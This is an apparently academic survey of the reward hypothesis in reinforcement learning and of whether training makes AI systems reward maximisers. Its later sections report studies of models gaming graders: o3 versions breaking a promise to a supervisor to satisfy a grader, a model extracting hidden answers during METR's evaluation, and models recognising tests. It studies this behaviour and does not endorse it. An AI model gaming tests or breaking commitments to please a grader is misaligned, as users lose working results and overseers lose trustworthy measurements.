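In the 2021 paper "Reward is Enough", Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup proposed a stronger claim, that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. One of their examples is a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. To do this well, it has to tell clean plates from dirty ones, remember where things are, predict from conversation that a mess is coming, and encourage children to make less mess. They infer that a single reward would lead the robot to acquire perception, memory, language and social intelligence.

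This claim is about what maximising a reward produces, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. Either could be true without the other. For example, rewarding a robot for cleanliness might make it very intelligent even if some other goal could not be expressed as a reward.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the robot could also keep the kitchen clean forever by destroying the plates, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a person has to add rules to the reward, and check them again whenever the family gets a parakeet or has a baby. Glukhov anticipates the reply that "cleanliness" was just a poor description of what the family wanted, and answers that the better description has to come from an intelligent human being. This is a good objection to the idea that a simple reward is enough, but not to the reward hypothesis, which doesn't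 specify who writes the reward or how hard it is to write.

Another critic, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The claim is ambiguous. It could mean only that any intelligent behaviour fits some reward function, which is trivial because any behaviour at all does. Or it could mean that an agent pursuing a simple reward in a rich enough environment would become intelligent, which is a real prediction.

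Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising a reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. They object to the assumption that the reward can be a single number, because animals and machines both must balance conflicting objectives. Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Whether a single reward can represent everything we might want is partly a mathematical question.

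### A task that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine that Alice wants a learning agent, Bob, to do a task. She decides what she wants, then translates it into rewards. She can use only Markov reward functions, in which the reward for a step depends on the current situation and action but not on earlier events. Most work in reinforcement learning uses rewards of this kind.

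In a version of one of their examples, a robot called Bob visits the kitchen and then the garden, and presses a red or a blue button in each. Alice wants Bob to press a different colour in each place and doesn't mind which colour comes first. Let a and b be the rewards for red and blue in the kitchen, and c and d the rewards for red and blue in the garden.

| Kitchen | Garden | Acceptable to Alice? | Total reward |
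|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | a + d |
| Blue | Red | Yes | b + c |
| Red | Red | No | a + c |
| Blue | Blue | No | b + d |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. So whatever numbers Alice chooses, she can't make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones. If she makes both acceptable policies optimal, the other two become optimal as well. She could reward only red followed by blue, and Bob would then do something acceptable, but the other acceptable policy would get a lower total. Alice has the same problem if she wants a robot on a grid to keep moving in one direction and doesn't mind which.

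In another of their examples, Alice cares what Bob would do in a place he never reaches. No reward can distinguish two policies that differ only there. Bowling and colleagues don't count this against the reward hypothesis, because the two policies produce the same experiences. That seems fair if goals are about what happens, though people sometimes care how someone would have acted in a situation that never arose, such as whether a friend would have lied.

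To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They used an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and in one experiment the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But few people have goals that resemble a random set of policies, so we can't infer how often a real designer would have this problem.

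They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single function that works in both. This matters to a designer who doesn't know where her robot will end up. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, overstate the main result by restating it as if every finite environment had a task that no Markov reward expresses. If all Bob ever does is choose one button in one room, Alice can express any task by giving the acceptable buttons a higher reward than the others.

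### The five axioms

A single reward value, such as 7, has no meaning by itself, and Abel and Ho suggest treating reward as a notation for preference relations. Two reward functions then mean the same thing if they order the options in the same way. On this view, the reward hypothesis is the claim that reward can express every preference relation that counts as a goal.

Bowling and colleagues worked out which preference relations a reward can express. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They say someone prefers one policy to another if, from some point on, she always prefers the histories the first policy produces. Rewards add up over time, with a discount that can vary from step to step.

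If someone's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some reward function can always represent them. The axioms guarantee a utility for every history, so we can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it produces. If a step takes the history's utility from 3 to 5, its reward is 2. But the reward for a step may then depend on everything that came before it. To get a Markov reward, which doesn't depend on earlier steps, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

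Their theorem is that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference if and only if some Markov reward function r and discount γ represent them in the following way. The utility of a step t followed by a history h is

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1, and one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high.

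The fifth axiom concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different histories, A and B. It requires the step to multiply the difference between them by γ(t):

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)].

An axiom about preferences can't mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues express this with lotteries. Suppose the step is an hour's wait and γ is 1. In the first coin toss, heads gives the agent coffee after the wait and tails gives it water immediately. In the second, heads gives it water after the wait and tails gives it coffee immediately. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the tosses, because both offer the same chances of coffee and of waiting, and the agent isn't allowed to care which drink is delayed. An impatient coffee lover would prefer the second toss, but she can still satisfy the axiom with a lower γ. If γ is 0.9, the axiom requires indifference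 when the delayed drink in each lottery has a probability of 1/1.9, or about 53%, and the immediate drink has the remaining 47%.

Because γ can't be negative, an earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse their order. Alice's order does reverse, because she prefers blue in the garden if Bob presses red in the kitchen, and red if he presses blue. Someone who likes variety has the same kind of preference if she wants curry tomorrow after eating pizza today, and pizza tomorrow after eating curry today.

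Because of the other four axioms, the disputes about expected utility theory also arise in reinforcement learning. No reward function can represent the preferences of the woman with a gap between the egg and the wedding album, or of people who choose as Allais described. Bowling and colleagues answer evidence about human irrationality by distinguishing a person's goals from the behaviour that emerges when she pursues them. That distinction accounts for people who make mistakes, but not for someone who has thought carefully and still finds two things incomparable.

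Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, are more concerned about such cases. They include the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that researchers in the field rarely question. The others are that researchers should concentrate on modelling environments rather than agents, and that learning ends when the agent finds a solution. They want to abandon those two, but ask only for more care with reward. Anyone who writes a Markov reward function forces her goal to obey all five axioms, even if she doesn't mean to. For instance, she can't treat happiness and justice as incomparable.

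A designer with such gaps could still pick one utility function from the set that represents her preferences. Her robot would then respect every comparison she does make. But it would also trade happiness against justice in every case, at an exact rate that she never chose.

### A limit on risk

Suppose an animal can forage or rest. Foraging yields 10 units of food and carries a 0.2 risk of injury, while resting yields no food and carries no risk. The animal's goal is to get as much food as it can while keeping its expected risk at or below 0.1. This is a constrained goal, meaning it combines something to maximise with a limit on something else.

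If the animal forages with probability p, it expects 10p units of food at a risk of 0.2p. The limit keeps p at or below ½, so the best plan is to forage half the time, which yields 5 units on average.

We might try to express this goal as a reward of food minus λ times risk. The expected reward is then p × (10 − 0.2λ).

| Plan | λ = 40 | λ = 50 | λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forage | 2 | 0 | −2 |
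| Forage half the time | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always foraging is best when λ is below 50, and always resting is best when it is above 50. At exactly 50, every plan ties, including the ones that break the limit. No value of λ makes foraging half the time uniquely best. Another reward formula wouldn't help, because the expected reward of foraging half the time is always halfway between the rewards for always foraging and always resting, so it can't be higher than both.

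The goal violates independence. Resting is better than always foraging, because always foraging breaks the limit. Independence requires this order to stay the same when each option is mixed half and half with resting. But resting mixed with resting is still resting, while foraging mixed with resting yields 5 units of food within the limit, so the mixture that contains foraging is better.

It also violates continuity. Resting ranks between foraging half the time and always foraging, so continuity requires some lottery between those two plans to be exactly as good as resting. But a lottery with any chance of always foraging has an expected risk above 0.1, which makes it worse than resting. Without that chance, the lottery is just foraging half the time, which is better than resting.

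Bowling and colleagues give a similar example of a constrained goal that violates independence, and report a 2020 argument by Szepesvári that one generally can't turn constrained goals into ordinary rewards. A defender of the reward hypothesis might answer that such goals are irrational, because the animal rejects a plan with a risk of 0.2 yet accepts a coin toss that may send it out to forage at the same risk. But people who manage many similar decisions often have good reasons to limit an average. A company that caps accidents per thousand deliveries doesn't have to apply the same cap to each delivery.

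### Do animals have goals like this?

Hamidi and Deacon use the theorem to argue that evolution produces a kind of goal that reward can't capture, though they don't contest the reward hypothesis "on its own terms".

They argue first that completeness fails. In their view, an organism's ultimate goal is to persist and replicate, and evolution has produced many ways of doing this that nobody can rank on one scale. For example, grass isn't better or worse than a grasshopper. They conclude that the goal has no complete ordering, so no reward function can represent it.

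But completeness is a condition on one agent's ranking of its own options. A grasshopper could rank everything it chooses between even if nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass. Likewise, if we can't compare a great swimmer with a great pianist, that doesn't show that either has gaps in her preferences. Evolution can't be the agent with the incomplete ranking either, since Hamidi and Deacon hold that it has no aims.

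They do try to connect the argument to individuals by citing theories that patterns of activity in the brain copy themselves, vary and compete within a single lifetime, as organisms do over many generations. A brain might then contain many solutions that don't compete on any common scale. But an agent can have a complete ranking of results even if its solutions are unranked, just as a cook who knows recipes from many unrelated traditions can still know exactly what she wants for dinner.

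Hamidi and Deacon also describe persistence as a threshold that an organism either meets or misses, instead of a quantity to maximise. But a threshold still gives a complete ordering, because every outcome in which the organism persists ranks above every outcome in which it doesn't, and outcomes on the same side tie. A reward of 1 for persisting and 0 for failing represents this ordering. To establish incompleteness, they would need to show that some viable outcomes can't be compared for the organism, rather than being tied.

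Their argument against independence is stronger. They think the drives that regulate body temperature and acidity work as criteria to satisfy, because both quantities have lethal limits. On this view, "gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget" is a constrained goal like the one above. If an animal has that goal, no reward can represent it.

A lethal limit applies to what actually happens to a body, though, not to an average. A person with an even chance of a body temperature of 24°C or 50°C has an expected temperature of 37°C but is in grave danger either way. An animal that maximises its chance of staying within lethal limits is still an expected utility maximiser. An animal that caps its expected risk would violate the independence axiom, but the existence of lethal limits doesn't show that animals do this.

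Behaviour could provide better evidence, because an animal with a cap on risk would refuse to exceed it however much food was on offer. Spurrett observes that very hungry animals forage in risky places, which suggests that they trade risk against food, although a cap that rises with hunger would also explain this. In their closing discussion, Hamidi and Deacon attribute the failure of independence to preferences that shift with context and internal state. That doesn't work as a separate argument, because they had already accepted that a theorist can include context in the description of the state.

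### Enlarging the state

Alice can solve her problem by making Bob remember the first button. The garden then counts as two situations, "garden after red" and "garden after blue", and she can reward blue in one and red in the other. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and co-authors resolved their own example similarly in 2022.

Memory also helps with some goals about totals. Suppose Bob receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive either 0 or 1 more. If Alice dislikes variation enough, she will want the total to be 1 every time, so Bob has to remember the first amount and choose the other. Abel and Ho mention 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on "stock-augmented" decisions, which allow for goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

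Adding history to the state makes the learning problem larger. If Bob presses one of two buttons at each of twenty steps, there are over a million possible sequences, and a reward that depends on the whole sequence may need a different number for each. Bob will meet only a small fraction of them in training. And if the state can include the whole history, we again get the trivial functions that fit any fixed policy.

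Adding information to the state can repair violations of the fifth axiom, but not violations of independence. If the foraging animal has ten days and a limit of one expected injury in total, we could include the number of trips so far in the state, reward the animal for food, and penalise a sixth trip heavily. Under the best policy, the animal would then make exactly five trips and bring in 50 units of food, the most that the limit allows.

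But this reward expresses a different goal. Under the original limit, the animal could do just as well by tossing a coin once, then foraging on all ten days if it lands heads and on none if it lands tails. That plan also averages 50 units of food and one injury, but the new reward would penalise it severely. The designer also had to solve the original problem to learn that the right number of trips was five.

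### Using several rewards

Vamplew and colleagues propose giving the agent several numbers at each step, one for each objective. Consider a taxi that has to balance speed against safety on three routes:

| Route | Speed | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Back streets | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Ring road | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For any two weights that add up to 1, the ring road scores 4, and at least one of the other routes scores 5 or more. So no weighted sum selects the ring road, even though it is the only route that doesn't do terribly on either criterion. Vamplew and colleagues are right that the weighted combinations Silver and colleagues had in mind can't represent a preference for it.

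A single number can still rank the ring road first if the reward for a trip is the lower of its two scores. The ring road then gets 4 and the others get 0. When the scores build up during the trip, the taxi needs to keep track of both totals, so the state has to grow here too.

Some preferences cannot be represented by a single number. Suppose passengers put safety strictly first and use speed only to break ties. They would reject any gain in speed, however large, if it made a crash even slightly more likely. Such preferences violate continuity. Even with a weight of a million on safety, a large enough gain in speed would outweigh a small enough increase in the probability of a crash.

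Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, since an animal must respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours or days. This doesn't follow, because a single reward could penalise pain heavily at every step and penalise hunger lightly at first, then more heavily as time passes.

Their best practical argument is that separate scores let an agent adapt. If a taxi has learned how each route scores on speed and safety, it can change routes as soon as passengers start to care more about speed. A taxi that has received only a combined score would have to relearn which routes are best.

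Someone still has to decide how to choose when one route is faster and another is safer. Vamplew and colleagues use a utility function over the list of scores to make this choice, so they reject a single additive reward more than they reject utility. Bowling and colleagues report a 2022 proof by Miura that several Markov rewards can express more goals than one can, and add that the extra goals violate at least one of the axioms. Some mathematical guarantees are also lost with several rewards. A finite game in which each player has a single payoff always has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Vamplew and colleagues point out that this is no longer guaranteed when players have several payoffs.

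A designer can also state limits directly instead of turning them into rewards. The foraging animal then keeps its original goal, but its best plan may require it to choose some actions at random. By contrast, with a Markov reward in a finite environment, at least one best policy is always deterministic, and standard algorithms can find one.

*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and proposes eliminating the reward function. An agent would instead plan with goals, constraints and a model of the world, and build long plans out of predictions about where shorter ones will end. One reason it gives is that no known method breaks a reward for finishing a game as long as *Zelda* into parts that an agent can solve separately. This complaint differs from Alice's because a reward of 1 for finishing *Zelda* and 0 for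 everything else does express the goal. The problem is that a player who has never finished the game learns nothing from that reward.

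## Does training on reward make an AI system a reward maximiser?

When a program finally finishes *Zelda* and receives its reward of 1, training makes the moves that led there more likely. After enough rewards the program may finish the game reliably, and people often call such a program a reward maximiser. They can mean three different things by this:

- **Training selects for reward.** Of the behaviours the program tries, training strengthens those that earn more reward.
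- **The trained system behaves as if it maximised reward.** It makes the choices that an agent seeking the most reward would make.
- **The trained system aims at reward.** It represents reward, or the process that awards it, and chooses actions because it expects them to earn more.

The claim about training implies neither the claim about behaviour, which is an as-if reading, nor the claim about aims, which is a mentalist one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it. Training had selected for reward, but the program didn't behave as if it maximised reward. A program that only looked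 up its moves in a table could behave like a perfect reward maximiser without aiming at anything.

### How a reward changes a network

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers written θ. Given a situation s, the network calculates a probability π(a | s) for each action a. In the simplest policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, the agent acts, receives a reward R, and a training program then changes the weights by

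Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

The last factor, the gradient, is the direction of weight change that makes the action more probable. The step size α is a small number that the programmer chooses. R is the reward, or the return if the agent takes many steps.

Suppose a robot can pick up a cup or leave it. To keep the sums easy, give its network a single weight θ, let the probability of picking up the cup be 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and set α to 1. If θ starts at 0, the probability is 50% and the gradient for picking up the cup is 0.5. The robot picks up the cup, and the outcome depends on the reward:

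| Reward | Change in θ | New probability of picking up the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 73% |
| 1 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | −0.5 | 38% |

The reward only scales the change. The robot's network receives a camera image and outputs a probability, and the training program multiplies the change by the reward afterwards. The robot would learn in the same way if it could not detect the reward. A network may come to represent reward if that helps it choose actions, but the formula does not require it to.

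The formula also shows why training selects for reward. Averaged over the actions the agent might take, the update is α Σ π(a | s) R(a) ∇ log π(a | s). Since π ∇ log π equals ∇π, this is α times the gradient of Σ π(a | s) R(a), which is the expected reward. On average, each update moves the weights in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. But training uses only the rewards the agent receives, and those depend on what it already does. If flipping a switch on the wall would earn the robot 1,000 points but the robot never flips it, those points never affect the weights.

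Most current methods use the difference between a reward and the average reward for similar attempts. If a language model writes four answers, and two earn 1 and two earn 0, the average is 0.5, so training strengthens the first two and weakens the others. If all four earn 1, nothing changes, because the effect of a reward depends on what the other attempts earned.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued from the role reward plays in training that trained systems probably won't aim mainly at reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward. This is a test of behaviour, but it requires a situation where the agent can get one without the other, which may never occur in ordinary training.

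His main example is an AI system that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is presumably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens the calculations that recognise rubbish and steer towards the bin. Suppose the system later works out what the button does. It can predict that if it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again. But its training has never strengthened an interest in the button, so this prediction gives it no reason to press. If it has come to care about tidiness, it has a reason not to, because it would then spend its time pressing the button and leave the rubbish on the floor.

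Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want high reward. The same reasoning would imply that people want to leave descendants because evolution selected them for doing so, but they came to want food and sex instead. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

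Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward. One of them, value iteration, estimates the value of every situation and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead to them. Turner points out that if such a proof applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take an extremely rewarding drug found there. The proofs don't apply because they require the learner to cover every situation and action, and a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

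Turner accepts that reward optimisers are possible. He thinks some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expected intelligent systems to have a weaker, secondary interest in it. He later added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's actions without having it predict their consequences.

He also argues that we shouldn't think of reward as a utility function, because it serves to change the network, not to measure how good an outcome is. This seems right about the trained system but not about its designer. When Abel and Ho treat reward as a notation for preferences, the preferences are the designer's. A designer can use reward to express what she wants, but training on that reward can produce a system that has different preferences.

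### Two policies with the same score

Suppose we train a program to write code. A grader runs some tests that the program can't see, and gives a reward of 1 if the code passes them all. One policy aims to write code that does what the user asked. Another aims to pass the tests. As long as the tests are hidden and correct, the best way to pass them is to write working code, so both policies write the same code. Say that it passes 90% of the time. They part only when the situation changes:

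| Situation | Policy that aims at the task | Policy that aims at the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, correct tests | Writes working code | Writes working code |
| The expected answers are in a file it can read | Writes working code | Copies the answers if this is the surer way to pass |
| A test contradicts the user's request | Follows the request and fails | Satisfies the test and passes |
| Nobody is grading | Writes working code | Has nothing to aim at, so its aim predicts nothing |

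Training on hidden, correct tests gives both policies the same reward, so it can't remove the one that aims at the score. But real graders have flaws. Suppose 2% of the training tasks contain a test that contradicts the request. The policy that aims at the task now passes 0.98 × 90% = 88.2% of the time. The policy that aims at the score also passes all the flawed tests, for a total of 90.2%, so training favours it.

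Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, raised this objection in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should select for that behaviour. Lukas Finnveden added that there may always be small differences between the reward and any other target. For example, if people rate a system's answers, the system can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what will impress them.

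The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that other things besides a slightly higher reward influence what a network learns. Programmers often use regularisation, which penalises some networks relative to others and could favour a policy with a slightly lower reward. A capable system that already cared about the task might also avoid experiences that would change its aim.

Turner's point about selection suggests another reply. A third policy could aim at the task but have a habit of satisfying the test when it contradicts the request. It would also pass 90.2% of the time. Flawed tests therefore select for some way of passing flawed tests, which might be a narrow habit or a general aim. The variety of the training seems to matter most. One habit is enough if the tests have only one kind of flaw, but if they have hundreds, a network would need either hundreds of habits or a single aim at the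 score. Turner similarly acknowledged that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward in all of them, though it would strengthen the rewarded activities just as much.

He also said that he hadn't analysed training that starts from a language model, which is how developers now usually apply reinforcement learning. The robot in his example begins without any thoughts about buttons, whereas a language model has already learned from text about graders, tests and rewards before it receives its first reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about them from the start. This makes his argument considerably weaker when applied to present systems.

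Another objection is that whether a system aims at reward depends on its algorithm. Some systems are built to predict where their actions will lead and choose the action with the highest predicted reward, so they do aim at predicted reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, describes the pseudonymous writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner partly concedes this by restricting his claim to model-free methods, so what he says about policy gradients doesn't necessarily apply to systems that plan.

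### Does reward hacking spread?

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend, such as copying the expected answers into a program. If a system that learns to hack one kind of task has only picked up a narrow habit, it shouldn't hack other kinds of task much more than before. If training has taught it to aim at the score, its hacking on other tasks should increase.

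Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small language model from OpenAI, in coding environments that it could cheat. They then tested it on new coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by hacking. The share of tasks it hacked rose from 3% to 38% on one set. It rose only slightly on another set of coding tasks and on short written tasks, such as a thank-you note that a grader scores by counting words like "grateful", though the model already hacked these written tasks often.

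They also taught some copies rules, including one against gaming evaluations, before the training that rewarded hacking. These copies still learned to hack the coding tasks, but they hacked the written tasks less than the copies that hadn't learned the rules. Together, the results make hacking look more like a skill that the model applies to similar tasks than a new general aim.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a broader change. They measure "reward-seeking", defined as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. To do this, they change those beliefs and see whether the behaviour follows.

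One experiment uses two copies of a model, each trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards one way of writing a list in code and users who prefer another. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences. If the model ignores the grader, it won't write more code in the grader's preferred style. The documents give users a different preference because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing, and follow the grader's style to please them.

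To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of a model, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had learned to please. But the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

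They then applied the method to models that had learned to hack through other training. For gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of gpt-oss-20b, swapping the preferences changed how often the model used the grader's favoured style by an average of 33 percentage points before the hacking training and 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the figure rose from 2 to 15. How a program writes its lists has nothing to do with cheating on tests, so the training had taught the models more than specific ways to cheat. But the change was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, and both measurements come from short coding tasks.

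### Breaking a promise for the grader

Højmark and colleagues also studied early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can then finish the job only by using it. The invented documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the job and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The models broke the promise at these rates:

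| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Tests of coding style showed the same trend. Across 14 sets of tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early version, but how it weighed users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another changed little. The evidence for an increase was mixed in two of the four main sets.

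This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but not yet that the model values reward as an end. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader only to protect some other goal. The promise task also doesn't offer the choice in Turner's definition, because breaking the promise both earns the reward and completes the job.

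One of their transcripts comes closer. A user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the late version of o3 gives an even number. They chose this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts.

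Researchers can also look inside the network. Højmark and colleagues report the AI company Anthropic's findings about its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was taking account of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This network therefore represented the grader and used that representation, although a network can learn by policy gradients without representing whatever awards its reward.

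A weakness of all such tests is that a model may recognise them. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that sides with users because it thinks the test's graders will reward this. Such a model would look faithful to users while doing what the test was meant to detect. Researchers also cannot rely on models to say when they notice a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models very rarely did so, but treats this rate as a lower limit, since a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

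### When a model cheats on its evaluation

Reward hacking makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

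| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It normally counts cheating as failure, which measures how well a model does the task as intended, whereas counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets the score. The two figures would be the same for a model that aimed only to do the task.

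METR also cautions that an evaluation's instructions and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a high rate doesn't depend only on the model's aims. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed to do so mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

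METR was testing a finished model, so nothing GPT-5.6 Sol did in the evaluation changed its weights, and its score was not a reward in the sense of the policy-gradient formula. A system that aimed only at the training signal, and knew that it was no longer in training, would have had no reason to cheat. The cheating fits a system that tries to pass whatever test it faces, or one with many habits that earned reward in training.

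More training doesn't necessarily help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid environments designed for AI safety research, and found that reinforcement learning did not correct their reward hacking. It describes the problem as a structural result of capable models optimising an imperfect proxy for the real goal. The formula would predict this if the flawed score is also the training reward, because the hack then earns a high R and each update makes it more likely.

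### Whose standard is it?

A system that closely tracks its score might still not have a standard of its own. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) separates two questions that enactivists tend to ask together: whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour, and whether the criteria come from the agent. Sutton, a computer scientist, also stated the reward hypothesis.

Rafiee and Sutton think evaluation is part of what a reinforcement learner does, because the learner can judge a whole course of action by its eventual results. By contrast, a system that learns from labelled pictures gets feedback only when someone supplies the label, and a thermostat continually compares the temperature with a target but assesses only the present moment. The reinforcement learner's criteria still come from outside, through the reward function. Rafiee and Sutton think that rewards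 for curiosity and methods by which agents discover goals make these criteria less rigid, but that no existing system has standards that arise from its own organisation, as a living thing's do on the enactive account.

Their positive answer depends on what we count as the agent. In the cup example, the training program multiplies by the reward and changes the weight, so the robot's network and the training program together evaluate behaviour, but the network alone does not. When a company releases a language model with fixed weights, it usually doesn't include the training program. The released model may still check its own work, but it uses the standards it learned in training, and the coin example shows that these can differ from the reward function.

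### When the description helps

Calling a system a reward maximiser predicts its behaviour best in situations that resemble its training, provided we use the rule the grader actually applied rather than the one its designer intended. For example, asking what would pass METR's tests would have led us to expect GPT-5.6 Sol to search for the hidden answer, whereas asking what the task's designer wanted would not. The description also fits systems that plan by predicting reward, to the extent that their predictions are accurate.

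The description "reward maximiser" is misleading when people treat it as a fact about what a system wants in every situation. Anyone who did so would have expected the program in the video game to turn back for the coin. They might also expect any sufficiently clever system to try to seize the button that delivers its reward. That claim needs separate evidence, because neither the formula nor a high score in training shows that a system cares about the button. The description also doesn't help predict what a system will do on a task that nobody grades, where it may fall back on habits, the user's request or a guess about what a grader would have liked.

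A developer who wants to stop a model from cheating needs to know whether it aims at a high score or has merely learned a habit. If the model has merely learned to copy answers from a certain file, she can train it on tasks where copying fails, and the habit should fade. If it aims at the score, the same training may teach it only that copying no longer raises its score. Højmark and colleagues worry about this second case because the model would then pass her next test and look for another way to cheat wherever it expected one to work.

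## Do language models have utility functions?

Researchers have also given language models thousands of choices between two outcomes and checked whether one utility function fits the answers. A good fit supports the claim that the model answers as if it had a utility function. Other experiments are needed to show whether that function also predicts what the model does outside the questionnaire, or corresponds to anything inside the network.

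### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, answering only "A" or "B". The list included "You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers repeated most prompts ten times and also swapped the order of the two outcomes.

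They turned these answers into utilities with a Thurstonian model, which treats an outcome's utility as a number that varies from one comparison to the next. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how widely its utility varies around the mean. The variation follows a bell curve. Whenever the agent compares two outcomes, it draws a utility for each and picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that it picks x over y is then

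P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z.

Suppose that in a Thurstonian model, tea has a mean utility 1 higher than water's, and each has a variance of 0.5. The variances add to 1, so the agent picks tea with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If coffee has a mean 1 higher than tea's and the same variance, the agent picks coffee over tea about 84% of the time. It should then pick coffee over water with probability Φ(2), or about 98%. Researchers can check this prediction against answers they left out of the fit, so the model can turn out to be wrong, unlike the trivial functions that fit any behaviour.

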